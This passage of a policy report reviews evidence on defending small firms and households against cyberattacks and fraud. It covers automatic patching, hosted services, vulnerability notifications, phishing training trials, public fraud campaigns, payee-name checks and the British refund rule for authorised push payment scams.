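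Even organisations that scan their own systems install fixes slowly. Verizon found that they fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. After a week, 60–70% of vulnerable machines were still unpatched, a share that hardly changed over four years. The decline in 2025 was mainly because the median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to fix, up from 11. Security Boulevard's *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative* (2026) reports that CISA has been considering cutting the deadline for fixing flaws in its catalogue from two weeks to three days. Few of the organisations in Verizon's data could meet that deadline manually.

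Attackers also use old flaws. Nearly half of the catalogued flaws that showed any activity were exploited almost every day of the year, and 80% of those dated from before 2024. A firewall that nobody has updated for three years is therefore a much bigger risk to the tile company than a laptop that is one week behind on updates.

### What automatic installation achieves

The clearest comparison comes from 2009, when web browsers still updated in very different ways. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, used Google's web server logs to see which versions people were running. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the newest version, which Chrome installed in the background without asking. The share was 85% for Firefox, which asked users first, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera, whose users had to download and reinstall the whole program. Chrome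 users may have been keener on new software, and one of the researchers worked at Google, which makes Chrome, but the gap between 97% and 24% is too wide for either to explain. The other browsers have since moved to automatic updates.

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,593 flaws in ten common desktop programs on 8.4 million computers. Fixes reached users significantly faster when programs had automatic updates. But the median share of vulnerable computers that had the fix when an exploit appeared was at most 14%. Automatic updating was often only partial at the time, because a program might download an update and then wait for the user to agree or restart.

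Phone owners often have to wait for security updates to reach them. Jones, Yen and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Android Security Updates*, found that manufacturers and American mobile networks took a median of 24 days to pass on Android security updates, and that users took another 11 days to install them. Automatic updates can shorten only the 11 days users take to install them.

WordPress shows the benefits and limits of installing updates by default. Since 2013 it has installed its own minor security releases automatically unless the site's owner or host turns this off. In January 2017 its developers fixed a flaw that let strangers rewrite pages, and they withheld the description for six days while sites updated themselves. After they published it, attackers defaced more than 1.5 million pages on sites that had not updated. The delay worked because few attackers studied the changed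 code without being told where to look. A tool like exploit_agent checks every release, so a supplier can no longer count on having that time before attackers find the flaw.

WordPress has offered every site automatic plug-in updates since 2020, but the owner has to switch them on and may never open that page of the settings. The tile company's website could therefore be up to date while its booking plug-in is two years old. Britain's NCSC now advises organisations to turn on automatic updates for all devices, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The agency expects AI to uncover many old flaws at once, which would bring more updates than people can install by hand.

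### The fear of a faulty update

Owners have reason to put updates off, because an update can break a program the business needs, change a screen staff know well, or restart a computer in the middle of an order. Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014), in *Betrayed by Updates*, interviewed 37 Windows users without technical training and found that bad experiences with one update made people avoid later ones, including security fixes. Suppliers could reduce the problem by releasing security fixes separately from new features.

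The best-known faulty update came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many would not start again until someone repaired them by hand. CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, which had their own technicians. A firm like the tile company would have had to find one while many other firms were looking too.

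Waiting a week to install an update gives others time to find its faults, but leaves the flaws it fixes open to attack. Suppose that 1 update in 500 breaks something and that a breakage costs the tile company £500. Waiting then saves about £1 per update. If an attack would cost £4,000, waiting saves money overall only when the chance of an attack through that flaw during the week is below 1 in 4,000. The chance may be that low for a drawing program on a laptop, but probably not for a firewall with a flaw that attackers are already using, because their tools try every address on the internet.

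Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, did this calculation more fully with data on real patches and found that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after release. When exploits arrive within days, both are too late for any system that can be reached from the internet. Suppliers can also send an update to 1% of machines first and stop if those crash. This protects a small firm, which cannot test updates itself, better than any delay it could choose.

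An attacker can also hide malicious code in an update, as happened to the network software company SolarWinds in 2020. Delaying installation would not have helped much, because months passed before anyone noticed the code. Such attacks are rare compared with attacks on machines that have not been updated, and an organisation with no security staff could not have detected the hidden code.

### Moving to a service that the supplier updates

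The second way to get a fix installed is to have a provider run the software. When the tile company rents its mail service from a large provider, the provider's engineers fix the mail servers for every customer at once.

In March 2021 attackers used several zero-day flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a mail program that customers can run on their own servers. Krebs (2021), in *At Least 30,000 U.S. Organizations Newly Hacked Via Holes in Microsoft's Email Software*, reported that the victims included many small businesses, towns and local governments. The flaws did not affect Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs for its customers, so organisations using it had nothing to install. Those running their own Exchange servers had to update them and then search for any hidden access the attackers had left behind.

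The customer of a hosted service still has to require MFA for staff, remove former employees' access, and keep administrator rights off ordinary accounts. The laptops and browsers that people use to reach the service also need updates. The customer should keep its own copy of important files, since a hosted service can usually restore deleted or encrypted files only for a limited time.

Customers and suppliers are slow to secure their cloud accounts. Verizon examined the cloud accounts of companies that supply services to others and found that only 23% had fixed every case of missing or badly configured MFA. Half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions remained after almost eight months. In another dataset, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without MFA on the cloud computers they rented.

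Verizon also reports that outside companies played a part in 48% of all breaches and 55% of those at small organisations. These figures don't necessarily count against hosted services, because they include breaches through a flaw in a supplier's product even when the customer ran the product on its own machines, as the Exchange attacks of 2021 would be. The main drawback of moving to a hosted service is dependence on the supplier, since one break-in there can expose thousands of customers who could have done nothing about it. For the tile company, moving is usually still the better risk, because the alternative is a server that nobody updates.

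### Warning the owners of vulnerable machines

Anyone can scan the internet for machines with a known flaw, so governments and researchers can warn the owners. Experiments with such warnings have had disappointing results.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, sent warnings about industrial control systems that strangers could reach, firewalls that left newer internet addresses unprotected, and machines that criminals could use to flood others with traffic. They varied whom they wrote to, how much they explained and whether they translated the message, and left one group unwarned for comparison. The most effective warnings gave full details and went directly to the contact in the public register of internet addresses, rather than through national computer emergency teams. Even so, most of the people contacted did nothing, many of the others fixed only some of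 their machines, and reminders did not help.

In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) tried to warn the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. Of the 35,832 reports they sent, 2,064 (5.8%) reached somebody. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the flaw, so roughly 2.3% of reports led to a repair. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable. Most of the others would have stopped being vulnerable without a warning, since the notified group did only marginally better than the group that received none.

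Two years later, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, used an experiment on more than 24,000 domains to look for a better way to reach people. Spam filters stopped many emails, recipients did not trust a stranger who wrote about their security, and some who understood the problem still hesitated to fix it. Telephone calls and social media did not look more promising than email. The low success rate is in line with the 3.3% of faulty SPF records that owners corrected after the emails from Czybik and colleagues.

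A warning works better when it comes from an authority that knows whom to call. CISA began its Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot in January 2023, as a 2022 law required, according to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot updates*. The agency looks for machines with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use. CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)* explains that regional staff then phone or email the owner with the device's make and model, its internet address, how they found the flaw and how to fix it. By the autumn of 2023, CISA had started notifications for more than 800 systems, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA launches two resources for ransomware vulnerability warning pilot initiative*.

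CISA later counted 1,754 notifications for all of 2023. Its follow-up scans showed that in 852 cases (49%) the owner had installed the fix, protected the device in some other way or taken it offline. The agency had no comparison group, so the 49% includes some owners who would have acted without a warning. It is still about twice the share of websites repaired in the 2016 experiment, a share that also includes repairs not prompted by a warning.

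This method is hard to extend to everyone. American law lets CISA require an internet provider to name the owner of a vulnerable system only if the system is of a kind used in critical infrastructure, and it excludes home computers and routers. Each call also takes staff time. In Britain, the NCSC's free Early Warning service alerts organisations that have registered their domain names and internet addresses, which few owners like the tile company's will do. In December 2025 the NCSC announced a trial of Proactive Notifications, in which the security company Netcraft scans for exposed flaws and emails the owners, who do not need to register. However, owners may not trust these emails, because an unexpected message about a security fault looks like phishing.

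For households, the internet provider may be the best messenger. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, ran a randomised trial with 220 customers of one provider whose cameras, routers or other devices had caught Mirai, malicious software that takes over such equipment. The provider restricted some customers' connections and showed them a page explaining what to do, and 92% of those infections were gone within two weeks. Email alone did no better than no warning, and 58–74% of infections disappeared even when the owner wasn't warned. Restarting a device is enough to remove Mirai, and is much easier than installing an update. The provider's customers also could not ignore its message, an advantage that researchers don't have.

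Authorities sometimes act on a compromised server without asking its owner first. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete the hidden access that attackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers in the United States, and tried to tell the owners afterwards. It did not install the security updates, so those servers were still vulnerable. Removing something that a criminal planted is easier to justify than changing the owner's software, which might break.

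### Devices and programs that cannot be updated

None of these methods works when the supplier has stopped making fixes. Routers, firewalls and cameras often stay in use for years after that because they still appear to work. Criminals use them to relay attacks that mostly harm other people, so the owner may never notice. Between June and October 2025, Verizon found 45,000 to 50,000 unsupported wireless modems whose control pages were open to the internet. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were breaking into old routers and selling access to them.

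The simplest remedy for a household or small firm is to use a router that the internet provider owns, updates and replaces. If the tile company bought its own firewall, somebody should write the end-of-support date on it and budget for a new one. Until it is replaced, blocking internet access to its control page removes the easiest way in, though attackers can still use flaws in the parts that must stay open. A camera that nobody watches remotely doesn't need to be reachable from the internet. Laws requiring manufacturers to state how long they will provide updates would help buyers choose, but they come too late for equipment already installed.

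Specialist software is harder to replace. A clinic's scanner may depend on an old version of Windows, and its supplier may refuse to support the machine if anyone changes it. A council may be unable to afford to move twenty years of planning records to a new program. According to Verizon, attackers first got in by exploiting software flaws in 40% of breaches in public administration and 20% in healthcare. Healthcare breaches include many mistakes by staff, and neither figure separates small organisations from large ones.

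The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 showed that computers still supported by their manufacturer are vulnerable if updates are not installed. *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (National Audit Office, 2018) found that it infected 595 family doctors' practices in England as well as many hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and the health service's digital agency had twice told organisations to install it. Most infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the update.

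The usual way to protect machines that truly cannot be updated is to put them on a separate network that can reach only what they need. A scanner that sends pictures to one server has no need to open email or accept connections from the reception desk. Setting this up takes a technician a few hours, and somebody has to keep the machines separate when the clinic adds equipment such as a printer. A new flaw in a program that only a few hundred clinics run may also wait longer for a detailed entry in the American government's public database of flaws, on which many scanning tools rely. Since April 2026 the database has given priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue and in software that federal agencies use, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

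## Public awareness campaigns and staff training

Automatic updates protect the tile company even when its staff aren't alert, but they can't stop the bookkeeper from paying a convincing false invoice. Governments, banks and employers therefore try to teach people to spot one. Teaching costs little to start and can reach nearly everybody, but it works only if people apply the lesson when a fraudster contacts them, perhaps months later.

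### How a warning is meant to work

A warning given in advance protects the bookkeeper only if four things happen:

1. She notices it among everything else she reads that day.
2. She remembers it weeks or months later.
3. She recognises that the message in front of her is the kind the warning described.
4. She acts on it even though the message is pressing her to hurry.

If four in five people got through each step, 41% would be protected (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Fraudsters target the last two steps. Older advice told people to look for spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing, but language models no longer make many, and in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written emails drew as many clicks as those written by human experts. Urgency interferes with the fourth step. Mobile UK's *Stop Think Fraud*, a page from the mobile networks' trade body, explains that people underestimate how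 differently they make decisions in a "hot state", when they are emotional and rushed. British campaigns therefore tell people to break off contact first and think afterwards.

### The San Diego trial

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, tested the most common kind of staff training, in which the employer sends simulated phishing emails and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight monthly rounds of these emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The centre had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. After a click, four groups saw different training pages and the control group saw only an error message.

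The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, but the difference depended heavily on the email. The table shows three of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, average of trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
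| Average of all ten | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Training helped most with the login alert, the kind of message that nearly every phishing lesson uses as its example, but few people fell for it anyway. Training made almost no difference with a plausible note about holidays, which nearly a third of each group fell for. The note did not look like phishing, so the lesson failed at the third step.

After eight rounds, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first. Hundreds clicked for the first time on the eighth email. They had not seen a training page before then because the system showed it only to people who clicked.

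Employees also had to take a yearly online course with videos and quizzes, much of it about phishing. Because they had joined at different times, some had finished the course within the month before a test email arrived, and others more than a year before. Both groups clicked at about the same rate. Everyone in the analysis had been assigned the course at some point, so the comparison cannot rule out a lasting benefit from taking it once, but it gives no evidence that repeating the course every year helps.

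Over half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and employees finished the material in 24% of them, so the pages had little chance to teach anything. Employees who completed an interactive page, which asked questions about an example email, were 19% less likely to fail a later test than colleagues who left the same page early. Ho and colleagues think the questions helped, because employees who completed a page of plain text did no better afterwards. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since people who work through a quiz may already be more careful than people who scroll down and press a button.

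### Trials with other results

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, found in one study that training did harm and in another that it helped. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a voluntary training page whenever they fell for a simulated phishing email. That half clicked 3,593 times, and the other half 3,087 times. Of the employees who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said it had made them feel that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack.

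*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which a company sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Among employees who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group, who were never told of their mistakes, entered a password on all three fake sites, compared with 0.7% of those who saw a training page. These percentages represent only about ten people out of 127 and one out of 151.

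Another group received no lesson, only an email warning of consequences after a failed test. This group did as well as the trained group at not entering passwords and better at not clicking. The researchers concluded that the reminder had helped and the content had not. This fits their interviews, in which almost all employees said they had not gone through the material. Training delivered a day later worked as well as immediate training. Neither rewards for reporting suspicious emails nor compulsory training for those who failed twice made a measurable difference.

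The two Zurich studies are easier to reconcile if the training makes staff more cautious only for a short time. Earlier research estimated that the effect of such an exercise lasts 10 to 30 days, so a study that sent emails a fortnight apart would detect it, while a 15-month study would mostly miss it. This does not explain why the trained half did worse in the longer study.

The content of the training page that staff see after clicking on a simulated phishing email may affect whether they click again. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 staff of an American university. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the paper estimates that clicking and then seeing the training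 page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase largely disappeared when the page used emotional language or explained how to report a suspicious message. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study could not test whether showing no page would have been even better.

Security training looks much more effective when researchers measure knowledge than when they measure behaviour. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies, expressing each effect in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared. Knowledge and attitudes improved by 1.02, a large effect. Behaviour improved by 0.36, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero. A certificate showing that all staff passed a quiz is therefore weak evidence that they will handle a false invoice correctly.

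### What carries over to a firm of eight people

If a phishing email of average quality reaches all eight people in a small firm, and they click independently at the San Diego rates, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.862⁸, or 70%, without training and 1 − 0.880⁸, or 64%, with it. Training therefore does little to hinder an attacker who needs only one mailbox.

The firm could not tell from its own results whether the training had worked. One test email per person each month comes to 96 emails a year, which would produce about 13 clicks without training and between 11 and 12 with it. Chance could easily account for that difference, and so could a change in the emails. When a training company shows the owner a falling click rate, she should ask whether the later emails were as hard to spot as the earlier ones.

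The reminder is the part most likely to work in a firm this size, and it costs almost nothing. If the owner sends two lines a month about a current scam and each person takes a minute to read them, a firm of eight spends 96 minutes a year, or £32 at £20 an hour. An hour-long yearly course costs £160 in staff time, before any fee. Herley's complaint that experts treat users' time as free applies strongly to the course but hardly at all to the reminder.

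Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and the employees kept using it for the whole 15 months. They estimated that if 100 people in a company of 1,000 received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. At that rate, a firm of eight would produce two reports at most, and it has nobody whose job is to read them, but its staff can simply tell each other. The most valuable report is from someone who has just typed a password into the wrong page, because the owner can then change the password and sign out every device before the thief does much. Only 6% of the Zurich employees who fell for a simulated email reported it straight away. A small firm may do better if its owner never blames anyone for owning up.

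In the survey by DSIT, 61% of businesses that had suffered a breach or attack acted to prevent another, most often by changing training or staffing (31%). Rather than training, Ho and colleagues suggest putting limited money into technical measures, such as security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. A small firm that has not yet set up passkeys will gain more from spending an afternoon on them than from a training course.

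### Public campaigns: recognition, behaviour and losses

Governments and banks run campaigns for the whole population based on much the same theory. Evaluators can easily measure whether people recognise a campaign. They can also measure whether people say they behave differently and, most importantly, whether they lose less money.

The figures on Cyber Aware mainly measure recognition. In DSIT's survey, 30% of businesses and 30% of charities recognised the campaign. The survey did not test whether those organisations suffered fewer attacks because of it. Simply comparing their attack rates with those of other organisations would mislead, since firms that have just been attacked have more reason to notice official advice.

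Take Five, a British anti-fraud campaign run by the banks' trade body UK Finance, tells people to stop, challenge the request and protect themselves by contacting their bank. There seems to be no published measurement of its effect on losses. The government's own campaign, Stop! Think Fraud, began advertising in February 2024. According to the Home Office's *Partner resource portal*, the campaign aims to get people to pause and check when they receive a suspicious message, and to get more individuals and small businesses to use two-step verification.

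The most detailed results for Stop! Think Fraud come second-hand from *A good start with a missed landing*, a blog post by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks. It reports that the campaign reached 96% of people and that 65% remembered it when prompted. In experiments, people who had seen the material were 27% less likely to fall for a scam immediately afterwards, and 8% less likely six weeks later. BioCatch does not describe how the experiments worked.

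If the effect fades at a steady rate, a fall from 27% to 8% in six weeks means it halves about every three and a half weeks. Someone who saw the campaign once would then get an average protection of about 2.6% over a year. Someone who saw it every four weeks, with the full effect restored each time, would average about 18%. A short burst of advertising therefore provides little of this protection over a year, however many people remember it.

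Campaigns would do better to promote two-step verification, because a person who turns it on once stays protected even after forgetting why. The Home Office's *Major campaign to fight fraud launched* reports that, at the launch, the NCSC's chief operating officer singled out two-step verification on a person's main email account.

The campaign was part of a strategy to cut fraud by 10% from its 2019 level by the end of 2024. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, described the published evidence on fraud against individuals as limited. BioCatch thinks advertising alone cannot meet the target. It points out that car theft fell substantially only once manufacturers fitted immobilisers, after drivers had been told for years to lock their doors. The company has an interest in selling the equivalent of immobilisers, but the comparison is fair.

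In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent customers over 40 a message through its online bank. It warned them about callers posing as the bank, the police or the tax office, and told them to hang up and ring the bank if anyone asked for their login code. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) is one of the few studies to test such a warning against actual fraud. It compared 247 customers who had been defrauded in the six months before or after the message with 1,200 other customers, and checked whether fraud had changed differently for people over and under 40 and whether people just over 40 were defrauded less than those just under. Neither comparison showed a significant effect, even though 149 of the 247 cases were telephone frauds of the kind the message described.

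The comparison around age 40 could have missed a modest benefit, because it included only 37 frauds and the bank did not know who had opened the message. An anti-fraud specialist at the bank also saw a problem with warning customers not to trust callers who claim to be from the bank, because customers who believe the bank may believe those callers too.

Personal warnings have done better, at least against mock frauds. Jensen and colleagues describe an American trial from 2003 in which volunteers phoned people whose names were on fraudsters' call lists. Those they warned were less likely to accept a fake sales pitch within the next five days. In a 2022 experiment with 2,600 people, a short video or text about investment fraud reduced interest in fraudulent offers, and the effect lasted at least six months when people got a reminder after three months. But these people had all received the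 lesson, which a mass campaign cannot guarantee.

London's Metropolitan Police combined both approaches in Operation Callback, which ran from February to April 2025. It targeted courier fraud, in which a caller posing as a police officer or bank employee persuades the victim to hand money or a card to a courier. Officers in three boroughs gave talks, distributed leaflets and fitted call-blocking devices. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* reports that offences with a financial loss fell by 50% in the area and losses by 67%, but it gives no comparison area. Police choose hotspots because fraud there has been unusually high, so some fall was likely anyway. A few large cases can also change total losses across three boroughs.

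| Campaign | Recognition | Behaviour | Fraud or losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Aware | 30% of businesses when prompted | No separate figure | No measurement |
| Stop! Think Fraud | 65% when prompted | More people said they stop and think | 27% fewer victims in experiments, 8% after six weeks |
| Spar Nord's message | No data on who read it | No data | No significant effect on fraud cases |
| Operation Callback | No figure | All surveyed attendees promised to change | Losses down 67%, without a comparison area |

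The Home Office began widening its Stop! Think Fraud campaign in April 2026 to cover more kinds of fraud, and plans to strengthen the campaign's advice for small firms with the Federation of Small Businesses. The Home Office could learn much more about the campaign's effect by advertising in some randomly chosen regions first and comparing reported losses there with those elsewhere.

### Advice that arrives when the money is about to move

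A warning shown at the moment of decision avoids the first two steps, because nobody has to remember it. The 2021 Zurich study tested warnings displayed above simulated phishing emails. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, the group with a short warning 1,427 times and the group with a detailed one 1,289 times. The warnings reduced clicks significantly, but the extra detail made no significant difference.

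Banks use the same idea on payment screens. When a customer pays a new account, the bank's app may ask what the payment is for and display a warning about the matching scam. The email result is encouraging but does not transfer directly to payments, because the warnings in that study appeared on simulated phishing emails. A bank that warns about every new payee will be wrong nearly every time, and customers will learn to tap through. A fraudster on the phone can also tell the victim which purpose to choose and explain the warning away. Warnings should therefore be rare and specific, and they work better with a delay that gives the victim time to speak to someone else. Banks have more reason to accept such delays when they bear some of the loss, and compulsory refunds are meant to ensure that they do.

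A single number to ring gives people something definite to do after they hang up. In Britain, dialling 159 connects customers of most large banks to their own bank. A caller can fake the number on the victim's screen but cannot easily intercept a new call made from another phone, so the customer does not have to decide whether the first caller was genuine. In 2026 the government replaced Action Fraud with a single reporting service, Report Fraud. Reporting mostly helps after the event, though a quick report may still let a bank freeze the money.

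The payment check works on the same principle, and a firm can make it a rule for every new or changed account. The rule must also cover requests from the owner, because a fraudster with a cloned voice will pose as the owner on the phone and demand an exception. If the owner has promised never to be annoyed by a call back, the bookkeeper can refuse an angry "boss" without having to judge whether the voice is real. There is no good trial of how much such rules reduce losses. From April 2029 the government will require electronic invoicing for all VAT invoices, which should make invoices harder to intercept and alter.

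Households can use a similar rule against cloned voices. Software can imitate a person from a short recording, so a mother may hear what sounds like her son asking for bail money. Since 2024 the FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word. The word should not be a pet's name or anything else a stranger could find online, and the mother should ask for it without giving hints. No published trial seems to have tested whether people remember to ask when they are frightened. A real son might forget the word, and a fraudster can claim to be too hurt to think. Calling the son back on his usual number needs no shared secret, so it is the better first habit. The family can use the word if he does not answer.

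## Making banks, telecoms companies and platforms answer for scams

A family's secret word or a firm's payment check works only if somebody remembers to use it. The companies that carry a scam can act even if the victim doesn't notice it, but for years most of them lost nothing when a scam got through. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to fraudsters. Singapore's rules can also make phone companies pay, and Australia's will extend to social media platforms.

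### One scam and the companies that could stop it

Suppose the bookkeeper's father, who is retired, sees a social media advert for a bond that pays 8% a year.

1. He clicks on the advert and leaves his phone number.
2. He receives a text that appears to come from a well-known investment firm and confirms an appointment.
3. An "adviser" rings and stays on the line while he opens his banking app.
4. He sends £12,000 to the account she reads out.
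5. The account belongs to a student who lent it to the gang for a fee, a role that banks call a money mule. Within minutes the gang moves the money on.

| Step | Who could stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | The platform | Check who is paying for the advert and whether they may sell investments |
| Text | The phone network | Refuse a sender name that its owner has not registered |
| Call | The phone network | Block faked numbers and numbers known for fraud |
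| Transfer | The father's bank | Check the payee's name, warn him, hold the payment |
| Criminal's account | The student's bank | Notice large sums arriving from strangers and freeze the account |

The false invoice from the tile company's hijacked mailbox involves no advert, text or call, so once the email has arrived, only the customer's bank and the thief's bank can step in.

UK Finance (2026) reports where British authorised push payment (APP) fraud began in 2025. Online platforms accounted for 66% of cases but 32% of losses, and phone networks for 17% of cases and 28% of losses. Email accounted for 1% of cases and 7% of losses, or very roughly £16,000 a case, against £1,100 for scams that began on online platforms. Banks did not know where 24% of the losses began, and they have an interest in stressing other industries' part. Still, the pattern is plausible, because fake online sellers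 take small sums from many people and false invoices take large sums from a few.

### Name checks, payment delays and blocking

**Payee-name checks.** When the tile company's customer enters the new account details, his bank asks the receiving bank whether the account belongs to the tile company. His app then shows a match, a near match or no match before he pays. Britain's largest banks introduced this service, called Confirmation of Payee, from 2020. It now covers about 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers. These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned.

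A name check exposes a payee who pretends to be somebody else, but it does not help a buyer who knowingly pays a stranger for a puppy that does not exist. Losses in 2025 fit that distinction. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), losses from invoice scams, impersonation scams and fraudsters posing as a company's chief executive fell to record lows, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams were the highest on record. Banks also improved their monitoring over the same years, so the name check cannot be credited with the whole fall. Fraudsters can get around the check by telling the victim that a mismatch is a known fault, or by registering a company with a similar name.

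The European Union is moving in the same direction. On 1 December 2026, a European Parliament committee backed rules that would extend name checks to every transfer. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), banks would also have to refund customers within 15 business days, under certain conditions, if fraudsters tricked them by posing as the bank. The final vote is due on 14 December.

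British transfers usually arrive within seconds, which leaves no time to investigate. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days. Bank staff use the time to call the customer, and several told Frontier Economics that a direct conversation often "broke the spell".

The Banking Protocol works on the same principle in branches, where staff who suspect a scam call the police. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid £16,000 for work on their gutters and went back to their branch for another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside. In 2025 branch staff made 12,034 such calls, and UK Finance estimates that the calls saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 each.

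Delays also inconvenience honest customers, such as a small firm that has to pay a supplier the same day. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments and saw no clear sign that people used Faster Payments less. Better information would let banks hold fewer payments. Mobile networks now send some banks live warnings through a service called Scams Signal. A bank would want to know, for example, that a customer paying a new account is on a long call from an unknown number, as in the father's case.

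**Calls and texts.** The sender of a text can show a name instead of a number, and phones group messages by that name. A fraudster who types in a bank's name can therefore make a text appear in the same thread as the bank's real ones. A sender register prevents this by letting only approved organisations use a registered name. Australia's register started on 1 July 2026.

Singapore set up a voluntary register in March 2022 and made it compulsory in January 2023. Its telecoms regulator reported that scams sent by text fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But the starting quarter included a wave of texts impersonating the bank OCBC, so some fall was likely anyway.

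Australian phone companies also have to identify and block scam traffic. They stopped 109.9 million calls (about 1.2 million a day) and 41.1 million texts between October and December 2025, according to the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026). The count leaves out calls that got through, and because blocked callers can try again for almost nothing, it reflects how often criminals try as much as how well the networks protect people. Fraudsters can also use messaging apps, which the phone network cannot filter, so protection there depends on the app's own controls or scam detection on the phone itself.

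**Adverts.** UK Finance and a large platform tested whether banks' information about fraudsters could improve the screening of adverts, and the platform detected 30% more fraudulent ones. UK Finance does not say how many the platform detected before, so the size of the benefit is unclear. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts (PYMNTS, *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections*, 2026).

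### The British refund rule

British banks already had to refund nearly all victims of unauthorised payments, in which a thief moves the money. Refunds for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the customer is tricked into sending the money, depended on the bank's goodwill. Many big banks followed a voluntary refund code from 2019, and its members refunded 68% of their customers' APP losses in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms.

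The compulsory rule took effect on 7 October 2024:

- It covers transfers between British accounts over Faster Payments and over CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments.
- It protects individuals, charities with an income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than 10 staff whose turnover or balance sheet is at most €2 million.
- The victim's bank refunds the money, normally within five business days, and recovers half from the bank that received it.
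- A bank need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, and it may deduct up to £100.
- A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent in ignoring warnings, reporting late, withholding information or refusing to involve the police. It cannot refuse on this ground, or deduct the £100, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made it hard to resist the scam.

The father would get at least £11,900 back, and the two banks would pay £5,950 each. The receiving bank's half was the biggest change, because the bank that gave the money mule an account had generally paid nothing before. If five victims each send £12,000 to the student's account, the student's bank now owes about £30,000, which gives it a reason to check new accounts more carefully.

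The rule has large gaps. It does not cover international transfers, transfers within one bank, disputes over poor workmanship, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, in most cases, transfers between a victim's own accounts. If the "adviser" had persuaded the father to buy cryptocurrency in his own name and then send it to her, he would probably have no right to a refund. Which? (2026), a consumer group, points to a sharp rise in scams that use international transfers or transfers within one bank.

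Coverage also depends on a business's size. The six-person tile company is covered if it stays below the financial limit, but a builder with 12 staff who pays a false invoice is not. The definitions don't mention public bodies, so a town council would probably bear such a loss itself. Businesses of all sizes lost £75.6 million to APP fraud in 2025, 13% of the total.

The exclusions also explain why published refund rates differ so much.

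| Share refunded | Period | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (54% before the rule) | January–September 2025 | Confirmed APP losses over Faster Payments (Frontier Economics) |
| 88% | October 2024–March 2026 | Losses in claims that banks accepted as eligible (Payment Systems Regulator) |
| 61% | 2025 | All APP losses, including international payments and larger firms (UK Finance) |
| 65% | First half of 2026 | The same wider total (UK Finance) |

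The 88% figure comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rule for Faster Payments. It excludes nearly a third of claims, because customers made about 438,300 in those 18 months and banks accepted 301,500 as eligible. The most recent figure comes from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

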